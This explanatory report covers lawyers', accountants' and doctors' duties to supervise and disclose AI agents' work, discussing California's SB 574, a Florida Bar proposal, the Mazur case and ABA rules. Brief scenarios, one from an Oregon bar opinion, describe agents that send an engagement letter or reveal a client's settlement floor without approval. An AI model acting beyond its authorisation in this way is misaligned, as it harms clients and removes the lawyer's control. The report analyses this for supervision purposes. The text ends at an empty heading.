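# Supervision and disclosure duties when AI agents do hidden work for lawyers, accountants and doctors

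## What counts as hidden AI work, and which professional duties does it touch?

A state or professional body licenses lawyers, accountants, doctors and nurses, and can discipline them when they practise badly. They have always handed part of their work to juniors, assistants and outside suppliers. The rules of each profession allow this as long as the professional supervises the work and answers for it. In the past few years they have also begun to hand work to artificial intelligence (AI), at first to chatbots that answer one request at a time and now also to AI agents. An AI agent receives a goal and carries out many steps towards it, using software tools, without a person directing each step. Hidden AI work is work done by AI that a professional presents as their own, or that someone relies on or answers for without knowing that AI did it.

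In a hypothetical case, an associate at a law firm gives an AI agent the file in a contract dispute one evening and asks for a motion to dismiss. Overnight the agent searches a case-law database, picks authorities, drafts the motion and revises it. In the morning the associate spends an hour tightening the prose. A partner reads the result, finds it persuasive, signs it and files it. The client's bill lists all of this work on one line as "drafting".

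The case is plausible. Thomson Reuters used nearly the same example to explain agents to survey respondents in its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026): a system that researches the law, drafts a document, looks for pitfalls and revises the text without step-by-step guidance. Even if the motion is excellent, the client does not know what they paid for, the partner may not know that an AI agent chose the authorities, and the judge has only the partner's signature to rely on.

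### Why licensed people may delegate

Most clients and patients cannot tell whether a motion is sound or a diagnosis careful until the harm has happened, so they rely on a licence instead of their own judgement. The state reserves the work for people who have shown they can do it, and can later suspend them or revoke their licences.

Read strictly, that would require the licence-holder to do everything in person, which no profession could manage. A partner cannot read every document in a large case, and a surgeon does not take every patient's blood pressure. So the rules permit delegation, which means giving a task to someone or something else while remaining answerable for it. The client gets faster and cheaper service and gives up little, provided the licensed person controls the quality of the delegated work.

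An agent fits this arrangement awkwardly because, unlike an associate or a paralegal, it has no licence or job to lose. All the accountability therefore falls on the people around it. *Accounting ethics in the age of AI*, in the *Journal of Accountancy*, applies this to members of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accounting body: "the responsibility for the final work product rests with you", whether the firm built its AI tool or bought it.

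Professionals' comfort with AI varies by task and field. In a 2024 survey that Thomson Reuters cites, more than 95% of respondents thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks. Only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, while 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax-planning strategy.

In everyday speech, "review" can mean supervision, verification or sign-off. Supervision is the instructing, monitoring and checking that a professional owes for delegated work. It involves deciding what the agent may do, watching how it does it, and choosing what to examine afterwards. Verification is narrower and means checking a piece of work against its sources or the facts. For a motion, that means opening each cited case and confirming that it exists and supports the point. Sign-off is the signature or approval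 by which a professional takes responsibility for the work, whether or not anyone checked it. In the illustration, the associate edited the motion and the partner read and signed it, but neither opened any of the cited cases. An invented precedent can read as smoothly as a real one, so even an experienced lawyer who reads the motion carefully may miss it.

How much a lawyer must check AI work depends on the task. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, addressed this in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* in The Bar Examiner, a lawyer who uses AI for document review must do more independent review than one who uses it to generate ideas. The tool alone cannot replace the lawyer's own competent work in either case.

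### Who does not know, and why it matters

Hiding AI work from a client touches the duties of communication, confidentiality and honest fees. A client who does not know about the agent cannot object to sending a confidential file through an outside company's system, weigh the risk of error, or question the price. In medicine, the closest equivalent to these duties is informed consent, which a patient gives after hearing the risks and alternatives. For US accountants, the *Journal of Accountancy* recommends determining whether the data are confidential, whether consent is necessary, and whether the client has specifically given it before any client data goes into an AI system.

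This kind of concealment is easiest to see in billing. Bloomberg Law (2026) surveyed 760 practitioners in law firms and corporate legal departments, and four in ten of those at law firms said their firms' bills do not mention lawyers' use of AI. The clients may still have known, since a firm can mention AI in its engagement letter instead. But few clients seem to be told at all. In a survey of the UK and Ireland reported in Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026), 7% recalled their lawyer raising it.

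Staff or outside vendors may use AI without telling the supervising professional, which makes it harder to meet the duty of supervision. A partner who believes an associate found the cases will look for an associate's mistakes, such as a missed authority or an overstated argument, and has no particular reason to check whether the cases exist. Supervisors may also be unaware of AI that is built into the firm's software. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) notes in *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026) that vendors are building agents into audit, accounting and finance software, so a firm may be using an agent that nobody there deliberately chose.

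There is little direct evidence of staff hiding AI from their supervisors. In a webinar poll for *Global talent trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accounting body, 37% of respondents said they used a personal or privately paid chatbot for work, and 73% said their employer provided a chatbot. The question did not cover whether a manager knew, and a webinar audience is not a random sample, but work done through a private account is hard for an employer to see. Law firms often have no rule that would reveal such use. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reviewed a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal technology company. In that survey, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plan to write one, and only 9% reported a written policy that their firm enforces.

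Hiding AI work from a court or regulator engages the duty of candour, which mainly requires that what the professional submits is true. If every authority in a motion is real and fairly described, the judge has an accurate picture of the law, whoever drafted the motion. Whether the lawyer must also disclose the use of AI depends on the court. Audit inspectors, however, read working papers to learn who performed each check and on what evidence, so a file that credits an employee with an AI agent's work misleads them even if all the figures are correct.

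*Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a summary by the legal training company Internet For Lawyers, lists communication with clients, confidentiality, reasonable fees, supervision and candour toward the tribunal as separate duties under Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer can satisfy one and breach another. For example, the associate might tell the partner about the agent without anyone telling the client, or the partner might file a notice with the court that AI helped write the motion without checking the cases it cites.

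### Who makes the rules

In the United States, a state's highest court usually adopts the rules of conduct for lawyers, bar associations interpret them in opinions, and a disciplinary body pursues breaches. The ABA drafts model rules that states adapt. Guidance on AI has come from all these levels. Internet For Lawyers keeps a non-exhaustive list, updated in July 2026, that covers sixteen states and the District of Columbia. Most of the documents are bar opinions, but New Jersey's guidelines came from its courts, Illinois's guide from its disciplinary commission and West Virginia's opinion from its Lawyer Disciplinary Board. Nearly all of them concern AI that drafts and reviews documents. Guidance specifically on agents came only recently, from the State Bar of California in May 2026 and from the New York State Bar Association in *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*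 (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October.

In accounting, professional bodies such as the AICPA write codes of ethics, state boards issue licences, and audit regulators set or enforce the standards for auditing listed companies. In medicine and nursing, legislatures define what each profession may do, and medical and nursing boards license and discipline practitioners. Legislatures can also pass rules that cover all three professions, such as requiring anyone who uses AI for a given purpose to disclose it. A hospital's lawyer, auditor and doctors may use similar software under duties that different bodies wrote at different times, mostly with human assistants in mind.

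### How many professionals use AI, and for what

The share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas in *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common purpose, at 53% of users. The most common tool was ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, at 63%, compared with 30% for the leading legal product, Westlaw/CoCounsel.

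Companies that sell to lawyers report higher numbers. The 8am survey, which LawSites covered in *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), ran in September and October 2025 and found nearly seven in ten legal professionals using generative AI for work. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on more than 700 lawyers. All 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. Firms could choose which questions to answer, though, so those that made little use of AI may not have given details. The Texas figure covers only one state, but it comes from a professional body that sells no software, and it is the more cautious one to rely on.

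For doctors, the best source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question on current use, 72% said they had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Some of that rise may come from the questionnaire, which listed 17 uses in 2026, up from 15. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts use at 81%, but that total includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. This unsure group is relevant here because doctors cannot check the output of a tool they do not know is there.

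Many of the uses physicians reported produce text that patients read or that goes into their records. Thirty per cent used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document billing codes, charts or visits, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages. Patients will usually assume the doctor wrote those replies. Seventeen per cent used AI for assistive diagnosis. The survey did not distinguish between types of AI system, so it gives no figure for agents in clinics.

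In accounting, ACCA collected 11,389 survey responses from 160 countries between October 2025 and February 2026, and 52% of respondents said they regularly use AI in their role. The share was 66% in the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, and 50% among small practices and sole practitioners. It was higher among the youngest respondents (56%) than among those aged 46 to 61 (44%), so those who prepare work may well use AI more than those who sign it. Software vendors again report much higher figures. CPA Trendlines, in *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice*, quotes 98% from Karbon and 88% from Intuit, but Intuit counted anyone who had used AI for at least one client service in twelve months, a much looser measure than regular use.

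Everyday use of AI in accounting is still fairly modest. Researchers from two UK business schools studied one mid-sized firm for a year, surveying more than 200 staff and conducting 50 interviews. ICAS (2026), the Scottish accounting body that commissioned the work, reports that 53% used generative AI to write emails and edit text, 46% to summarise meetings or documents, and 33% for spreadsheets and other software tasks.

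Figures for agents are lower and less reliable. In the ACCA survey, 31% of respondents said their organisation was deploying agents for finance and accounting work, 49% said it was not, and the rest did not know. In a Thomson Reuters survey of more than 1,500 people in law, tax, corporate risk and government, 15% said their organisations used agents and another 53% said theirs were planning or considering it. The top uses were running workflows, research, writing, data analysis and risk reporting. Some respondents confused agents with ordinary generative AI, so some of the 15% may not be using agents in the strict sense. Lawyers in the survey were divided. One US corporate attorney welcomed agents that could deliver legal services in the attorney's absence, while a law-firm attorney objected that the technology "removes oversight a step too far".

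### What makes oversight meaningful

That objection needs a standard to measure it against. Oversight of AI work is meaningful, as the term is used from here on, when all of the following hold:

1. The professional knows that AI did the work, and which parts of it.
2. The professional can judge the work, which takes knowledge of the field and some grasp of how the system goes wrong.
3. The professional has the time to check it, and the records to check it with: the sources, and a log of the steps that the agent took.
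4. The professional can change the work or stop it before it takes effect.
5. The professional answers to someone for failing to do these things.

This is a working test, not wording from any professional code. A signature by itself only makes the signer answerable for the work. In the illustration, the partner is answerable for the motion once they sign it, but if the associate didn't mention the agent, the partner didn't know what kind of error to look for.

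Knowing that AI did some of the work would not be enough without the ability to judge that work, and training is uneven. In the 8am survey, according to the North Carolina Bar Association, 54% of respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to. Among physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association, 27% had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot.

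Whether a partner has enough time and records to check an agent's work depends on how the firm arranges that work. An agent can produce more overnight than a partner can verify in a morning, and without a log the partner sees the authorities the agent chose but not the ones it passed over. A partner can stop a motion because the draft waits for a signature. The partner has less control once an agent has standing access to the firm's email and client files, because it could send a letter to the other side before any lawyer has read it. The State Bar of California singles out such access as a risk when explaining why more autonomy calls for stronger oversight.

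## Which legal work may a lawyer hand to an AI agent?

The question of whether a lawyer may give a task to an AI agent comes before the question of how closely the lawyer must supervise it. If the rules require the lawyer to do a task personally, delegating it is a breach even if the lawyer checks the work carefully afterwards. Three attempts to define which tasks are reserved in this way have appeared since September 2025: a California statute on generative AI, a proposed Florida ethics opinion on agents, and an English court case about human staff that depended on almost the same words.

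### California's ban on delegating the practice of law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The central sentence of the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), is short: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The same section then sets duties for an attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law". The attorney must:

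- keep confidential, personal identifying and other nonpublic information out of any system that people outside the attorney's control could use to see it;
- take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of the output, including every case and statutory citation;
- take reasonable steps to correct errors and inventions in any material the attorney uses;
- disclose the use of generative AI to the court for documents submitted there, and consider disclosing it when AI helps create content for the public.

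The statute covers any system that "can generate" synthetic content such as text. Legislative staff pointed out that this probably includes the AI features in legal research platforms, so a lawyer who never opens a chatbot may still have these duties. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, which says the confidentiality rule may put some consumer chatbots off limits. The rule fits agents less well because it concerns information that the attorney "inputs", whereas an agent with standing access to a firm's files retrieves what it needs by itself.

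Under a separate rule, no paper filed in any court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Holland & Knight notes that this applies to every citation, whether it came from AI, an associate, a research service or an old brief. It also applies whether or not the citation is correct. In the earlier example of the overnight motion, neither the associate nor the partner opened any of the cited cases, so filing the motion in a California court would break the rule.

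Earlier versions of the bill required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The phrase comes from *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal in which a lawyer had filed fabricated quotations. Before passing the bill, the legislature dropped "read and" and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney". A partner can therefore probably rely on an associate's check, provided the associate also counts as responsible for the filing. It is less clear how much reading the check requires. Holland & Knight suggests that reasonable verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. It is hard to confirm that an authority supports the point without reading at least the relevant passage.

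Courts enforce the citation rule through sanctions. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, says the State Bar would handle breaches of the other attorney duties. An opponent who finds an invented case must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before filing a sanctions motion, and the lawyer gets the same period if the judge raises the problem. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The section does not apply to discovery motions, which concern what evidence each side must hand over.

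### How much the ban covers

SB 574 does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law", and California courts have long read "the practice of law" broadly. In *People v. Merchants Protective Corp.* (1922), where a corporation was accused of practising law, the court approved an 1893 definition that covers legal advice and "the preparation of legal instruments and contracts by which legal rights are secured".

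Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, applied that definition to the ban a month before the governor signed it. If drafting is the practice of law, and an attorney may not delegate the practice of law, then an attorney may not have AI draft a contract, however carefully the attorney checks the result, because the ban has no exception for supervised work. Later California case law narrows the problem only a little. Courts have held that clerical document preparation is not the practice of law, but that customised software suggestions on how to complete certain court filings are. On this reading, even asking an AI system which form to file could be unlawful, and Fraser warned of an "existential threat" to products that prepare research or documents for attorney review.

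Holland & Knight reads the ban much more narrowly. It says AI can assist with research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence, while attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgement and analysis behind the work.

The text of the statute favours this second reading. It requires attorneys to verify citations in AI output and correct errors in the material they use, which would make little sense if they could not use AI for research or drafting. It also forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, but the sentence about attorneys does not include "any part". The legislative record also supports this reading. Staff described drafting simple briefs as a task on which AI could save lawyers hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), written before the delegation clause entered the bill, called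 these systems unsuited to practising law "unsupervised". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs". The word "fully" is not in the statute, and a press release does not bind a court, but it is some evidence of how the governor understood the bill he signed. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* also says the clause is unlikely to change much about how lawyers use AI.

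On the narrow reading, the ban may add nothing to lawyers' existing duties. Lawyers already answer for their work, and the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* treats supervising technological agents as part of competence. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart (not Holland & Knight) gives that objection some weight but replies that court rules and ethics opinions vary from place to place, and that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce.

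Even on the narrow reading, the ban can add something, depending on what "responsible for the legal judgement" means. If it means answerable, the partner in the overnight example complies by signing. If it means that a lawyer must have exercised the judgement, the associate and partner may both be in breach, because the agent chose the authorities and built the argument while the associate tidied the prose. Under the second meaning, signing a motion without examining it would itself be a violation, even if the motion was excellent. No court has yet chosen between the two meanings, because the law is not in force.

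A constitutional challenge to SB 574 could also come first. Fraser points out that courts, not legislatures, admit and regulate lawyers in the United States, and that the Supreme Court of California issues the state's rules of professional conduct. The legislature's power to regulate lawyers' use of AI could depend on whether judges see SB 574 as attorney regulation or consumer protection.

### Florida's proposed list

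Under a proposed advisory opinion from the Florida Bar, AI agents should never take depositions (question witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything that calls for an attorney's own judgement, according to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. As of 5 December 2026, the Bar's ethics review committee had not voted on the opinion but was due to do so in the week of 7 December. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably take the final vote in spring.

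Even if adopted, the list would not be binding, because Florida's ethics opinions are advisory (The Florida Bar, *Opinion 24-1*, 2024). That earlier opinion lets lawyers use generative AI if they protect confidentiality, provide competent work and bill properly. It also warns that relying on AI for research, drafting, communication or client intake carries many of the same dangers as relying on inexperienced help. This implies that a lawyer may use AI for those tasks under supervision.

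Depositions and negotiations are sensible tasks to single out because they happen live. A lawyer can correct a bad paragraph before anyone else sees it, but an offer to the other side takes effect when the agent makes it. The third category is much harder to apply. Choosing authorities for a motion and deciding whether an email is privileged (the other side has no right to see it) both call for judgement. If the Bar reads "own judgement" broadly, the list covers most of what lawyers do and has the same problem as Fraser's literal reading of SB 574.

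The proposal also shows why agents are difficult to sort by task. A lawyer might ask an agent with broad access to manage a calendar, which sounds clerical. The agent could then assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and write agendas. The lawyer would then also have delegated the handling of confidential conversations, perhaps without realising it. Lawyers therefore need to consider the steps an agent can take as well as the name of the job.

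### The English dispute over supervised staff

English courts have recently argued over whether "assisting" a lawyer differs from doing the lawyer's work under supervision. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a law firm instructed Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to claim unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, signed the document setting out the claim (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The defendants challenged this because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" for authorised individuals.

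In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. Clyde & Co lists trainees and some legal executives among those affected. Miller and Nelson (2026), who acted for the legal executives' professional body in the appeal, write that the ruling left litigation firms uncertain for six months about work they had routinely given to such staff.

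The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. *Mazur no more as clarity returns* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that the judges held the High Court was wrong to distinguish between supporting a solicitor and conducting litigation under the solicitor's supervision. An unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised individual who retains responsibility for it. The authorised individual is then "the person carrying on the conduct of litigation", according to the judgment as quoted in *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026).

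According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, delegation requires proper direction, management, supervision and control. Being named on the file is therefore not enough for a lawyer to retain responsibility for the work. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) explains that the court left the detailed supervision requirements to regulators.

Under SB 574, AI may "assist" in the practice of law, but an attorney may not "delegate" it to AI. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar distinction. The English experience suggests that courts will struggle to apply SB 574's distinction by asking who performed a task, because drafting a claim for a solicitor to approve can look like assistance or delegation. The Court of Appeal asked instead who directs the work and is responsible for it, which makes the quality of supervision central. But its holding in *Mazur* concerns an "unauthorised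 person", in that case a human employee, and does not decide whether a solicitor may have software conduct litigation.

### Five tasks under each rule

The table applies these rules to five common tasks. The entries are inferences from the rules' wording, since no court or bar has ruled on the tasks individually. The *Mazur* column covers only human staff.

| Task | SB 574, read literally | SB 574, as Holland & Knight reads it | Florida proposal | *Mazur*, for supervised staff |
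|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client intake | Collecting facts perhaps; advice no | Yes, without unreviewed advice | Yes, if the client knows it is AI | Yes |
| Document review | Unclear | Yes, with checking | Sorting yes; judgement calls no | Yes |
| Drafting | No | Yes, if a lawyer stands behind the analysis | Probably, for a lawyer to review | Yes |
| Settlement negotiation | No | Preparation yes; live bargaining doubtful | No | Yes, where it is part of the litigation |
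| Filing | Uploading perhaps; deciding to file no | Yes, once a lawyer has verified and approved the paper | Uploading perhaps; deciding to file no | Yes |

Intake starts as clerical work and can turn into legal advice within one conversation. An agent that asks a caller for the date of an accident is doing a receptionist's job. If it then tells the caller that the deadline for suing has passed, it is giving legal advice under the 1893 definition. The caller may then give up a valid claim before any lawyer hears of it. Intake also collects addresses, medical details and financial records, which SB 574 lists as personal identifying information, so a California firm needs a system with restricted access. The Florida proposal recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program.

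In document review, an agent might sort 50,000 emails into relevant and irrelevant piles. A lawyer who reads only the relevant pile can remove emails that don't belong there but will not find relevant ones the agent discarded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that AI tools can overlook key information that traditional human review would find. Allowing lawyers to delegate the sorting therefore does little for the client unless somebody also checks a sample of the discarded pile.

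The two readings of SB 574 differ most on drafting. Read literally, the ban would cover the first draft of a routine lease. The narrower reading would allow AI to draft the lease, and the attorney would need only to take reasonable steps to verify the output. A motion would get a stricter check because the attorney must personally verify its citations, a rule that applies only to papers filed in court.

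Suppose a lawyer authorises an agent to negotiate a settlement of between $40,000 and $60,000. The lawyer could argue, under Holland & Knight's reading, that setting the range was the legal judgement and the bargaining only carried it out. That argument is weak if the other side reveals a new fact during the negotiation, because the agent would have to decide whether the range still made sense. Florida's proposal avoids the issue by barring agents from negotiating at all. An agent could still research comparable settlements and draft an offer for the lawyer to send.

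Filing a paper involves deciding that it is ready and sending it to the court. California law requires an attorney of record to sign the paper, and SB 574 adds the check on citations. COPRAC, the State Bar of California's ethics committee, says attorneys must ensure that no document goes to a court without an attorney's review and approval. An agent could upload the motion after those steps, but it should not hold filing credentials that let it skip them.

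## What must a lawyer do to supervise an AI agent?

American lawyers already have rules for supervising other people's work. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Model Rule 5.3 covers that of nonlawyers such as paralegals, investigators and outside suppliers. Most states have adopted some version of both. Neither ABA rule mentions AI. In August 2026 a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. For now, lawyers have to work out how rules written for people apply to software that plans and acts by itself.

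### Who owes the duty, and when a lawyer answers for someone else

Partners and other lawyers who manage a firm must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that its people follow the professional rules. A managing partner can breach this duty without working on the matter that went wrong, for example by never setting a policy on who may upload client files to outside software. Lawyers who directly supervise someone must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person's conduct complies with those rules.

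The Model Rules define "reasonable" as what a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer would do, so the amount of supervision varies. Under the ABA's comments to Rule 5.1, informal supervision and periodic review are usually enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate procedures. Under the comments to Rule 5.3, supervisors should also account for nonlawyers' lack of legal training and the fact that no professional body can discipline them. Both points also apply to AI agents.

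Reasonable efforts are not a guarantee. If a paralegal leaks a client's secret despite good training and sensible safeguards, the supervising lawyer has not necessarily breached any rule. The lawyer answers for the paralegal's misconduct itself only if the lawyer:

- ordered it;
- approved it, knowing specifically what it was; or
- as a manager or direct supervisor, knew of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and did not take reasonable action.

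Knowledge here means actual knowledge, although a disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances.

That limit matters when the AI work is hidden. In the overnight motion example, if the associate never mentioned the agent or the unchecked citations, the partner is probably not responsible under Rule 5.1 for the associate's failure to check them. The partner may still have breached the separate duty to supervise, for instance by never asking how the associate found the authorities. By signing the motion, the partner also takes on duties to the court that do not depend on Rule 5.1.

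The partner's instructions would not automatically excuse the associate. Under Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer must follow the professional rules even when acting on orders, unless a supervisor has reasonably resolved an arguable question. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, so a junior lawyer must judge independently whether using one as directed meets their own obligations.

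### The change from "assistants" to "assistance"

In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Model Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". Law firms had begun to send work to outside companies and store files on the internet, and the ABA wanted to make clear that the rule covered services as well as employees. It also added a comment with examples: hiring an investigator, having a company build a document database for a large case, sending papers out for scanning, and storing client information with an online service.

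Under the same comment, what counts as reasonable efforts with outside help depends on the provider's education, experience and reputation, the nature of the service, the terms protecting client information, and the law where the provider does the work. If a client insists on a particular provider, the lawyer and client should ordinarily agree on who will monitor it.

The ABA changed the title of Model Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance," a word that fits an AI agent more easily. The sponsors of a 2019 ABA resolution on AI argued in a supporting report that the new title brought in nonlawyers of any kind, human or not. But the ABA changed little in the rule's main text, which still requires reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. An online storage service is not a person either, but people run it, and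 a lawyer can ask them about their security and hold them to a contract. With an AI agent, however, nobody at the company that makes it decides which cases it will cite in a particular motion.

California's Rule 5.3 still has the old title, "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants", which may help explain why the state's ethics committee looked elsewhere for a duty to supervise AI agents.

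### An assistant, a vendor's service or a tool

Bar authorities have classified AI differently under these rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations* (2024) treats AI much like an assistant. It reads Rule 5.3 as covering non-human entities, according to Gatto in *NY State Bar Association Joins Florida and California on AI Ethics Guidance*. Under that reading, a lawyer would have to instruct the system, monitor it and review its work, roughly as with a paralegal.

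The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, covers only chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and client intake. It treats buying a chatbot as outsourcing under Rule 5.3, so lawyers must ensure that the vendor performs competently and protects confidential information. That may mean checking references and credentials, learning the vendor's security and hiring practices, and signing a confidentiality agreement. Because a chatbot often runs on another company's model, the lawyer should also investigate the companies the vendor relies on.

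An AI system from a vendor with excellent references and security can still cause problems, as an example in the opinion shows. A lawyer gives an AI system the goal of getting a website visitor to become a client. The system creates one agent to gather information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details into the firm's records. One of these agents sends the letter to further the goal, without the lawyer's approval. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the visitor may now be the lawyer's client without the lawyer knowing it.

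The Oregon State Bar applies Rule 5.3 to what a lawyer's chatbot does. It advises lawyers to arrange for a responsible lawyer to be notified automatically of each conversation and to review it promptly. The responsible lawyer may delegate this to trained staff. If the chatbot can act by itself, for example by sending an email, the bar says it would be prudent to require a lawyer's approval. A lawyer who reviews a conversation afterwards can correct a false statement, but if the chatbot has already sent an engagement letter, the visitor may have relied on it.

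California treats an AI agent as a tool. COPRAC, the state bar's ethics committee, says in a footnote to its 2026 guidance that the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". It uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense and applies Rules 5.1 to 5.3 only to the supervision of people. If a paralegal uses an agent, the lawyer must supervise the paralegal under Rule 5.3 and also use the agent's output competently.

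The table shows how these classifications would change a lawyer's duties. The last row is an inference from the rules, since the bar documents contain no analysis of it.

| | Assistant | Vendor's service | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 5.3 | 5.3, as outside help | 1.1, competence |
| Who owes the duty | The firm's managers and the lawyer directing the agent | The firm's managers and the lawyer engaging the vendor | Each lawyer who uses the agent or its work |
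| Before use | Give instructions and set limits | Check the vendor's reliability, security and contract terms | Learn what the system can do, what it can access and how it fails |
| During use | Monitor the agent and review its work | Monitor the service | Review, verify and correct the output |
| If the agent makes a serious error | Ask whether supervision was reasonable, and whether the lawyer ordered, approved or knew of the act | Ask whether the lawyer chose and monitored the vendor reasonably | Ask whether the lawyer's own work, including the use of the agent, was competent |

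The classification matters most when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Suppose an agent with access to a firm's email sends the other side a letter that reveals the client's lowest acceptable settlement. Under Rule 5.3, the lawyer is responsible for the disclosure if the lawyer ordered it, approved it, or knew about it in time to stop it and failed to act. Here the lawyer neither approved the letter nor knew about it in time, and whether the lawyer ordered it is debatable. A lawyer could argue that giving an agent a goal is like telling a paralegal to settle a case, which is not an order to reveal the client's secrets. If that argument succeeded, the lawyer would answer only for poor supervision, and nobody would answer for the disclosure itself.

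If the agent is a tool, that argument is much weaker. The lawyer connected software to the firm's email and allowed it to send messages, so the letter is part of the lawyer's own handling of the case. Treating the agent as a tool seems to fit better, because the lawyer or firm chose its permissions and could have withheld the power to send. In practice, lawyers can protect themselves by removing the agent's ability to take forbidden actions.

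The tool view has weaknesses too. Competence is mainly a duty of the lawyer doing the work, so it barely covers a managing partner who bought the system and never used it. The standard can also be lenient. California's Rule 1.1 prohibits only incompetence that is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, so one ordinary lapse in reviewing an agent's work may not breach it, although a false citation in a court filing could still breach other rules. Firms therefore also need Rule 5.1, which makes managers responsible for policies and training.

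The New York State Bar Association's October 2026 guidelines, which are not binding, use several of these categories at once. They have separate provisions on the responsibilities of firms and managers (9A), direct supervision of lawyers (9B) and junior lawyers (9C). Guideline 9D covers "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" together, and a separate guideline, 9E, covers "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". That authority to act made the 3 a.m. letter possible. *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that one stated aim of the guidelines is to keep legal decisions "in human hands".

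### How much checking the ABA expects

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the usual starting point for how closely lawyers should check AI work. It treats verification as part of the duty of competence and applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 mainly to firm policies, staff training and outside vendors. It sets no fixed amount of checking; the amount depends on both the tool and the task.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not necessarily read them all. The lawyer can first test the tool on a subset, by reading those contracts in full and comparing them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may have grounds to rely on the tool for the rest. A tool built for legal work may also need less independent checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting the results.

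Suppose a client is buying a company with 400 leases and wants to know which ones let the landlord end the lease if the company is sold. The lawyer tests the AI tool on 40 leases, finds no errors, and relies on its summaries of the other 360. Whether that is wise depends on how often the tool would miss a clause and how much harm a missed clause would do. But the test gives the lawyer at least some evidence of the tool's accuracy, which reading all 400 summaries without opening a lease would not.

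Both permissions are harder to apply to agents, because an agent may search different sources or take different steps on each matter, while a tool that summarises leases does the same job each time. A lawyer can infer little from forty good summaries about whether an agent will choose the right authorities for a motion, and nothing about whether it will send an email without permission. The lawyer could test those behaviours too, but the tests would have to cover the agent's searches and actions.

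### California's stricter guidance

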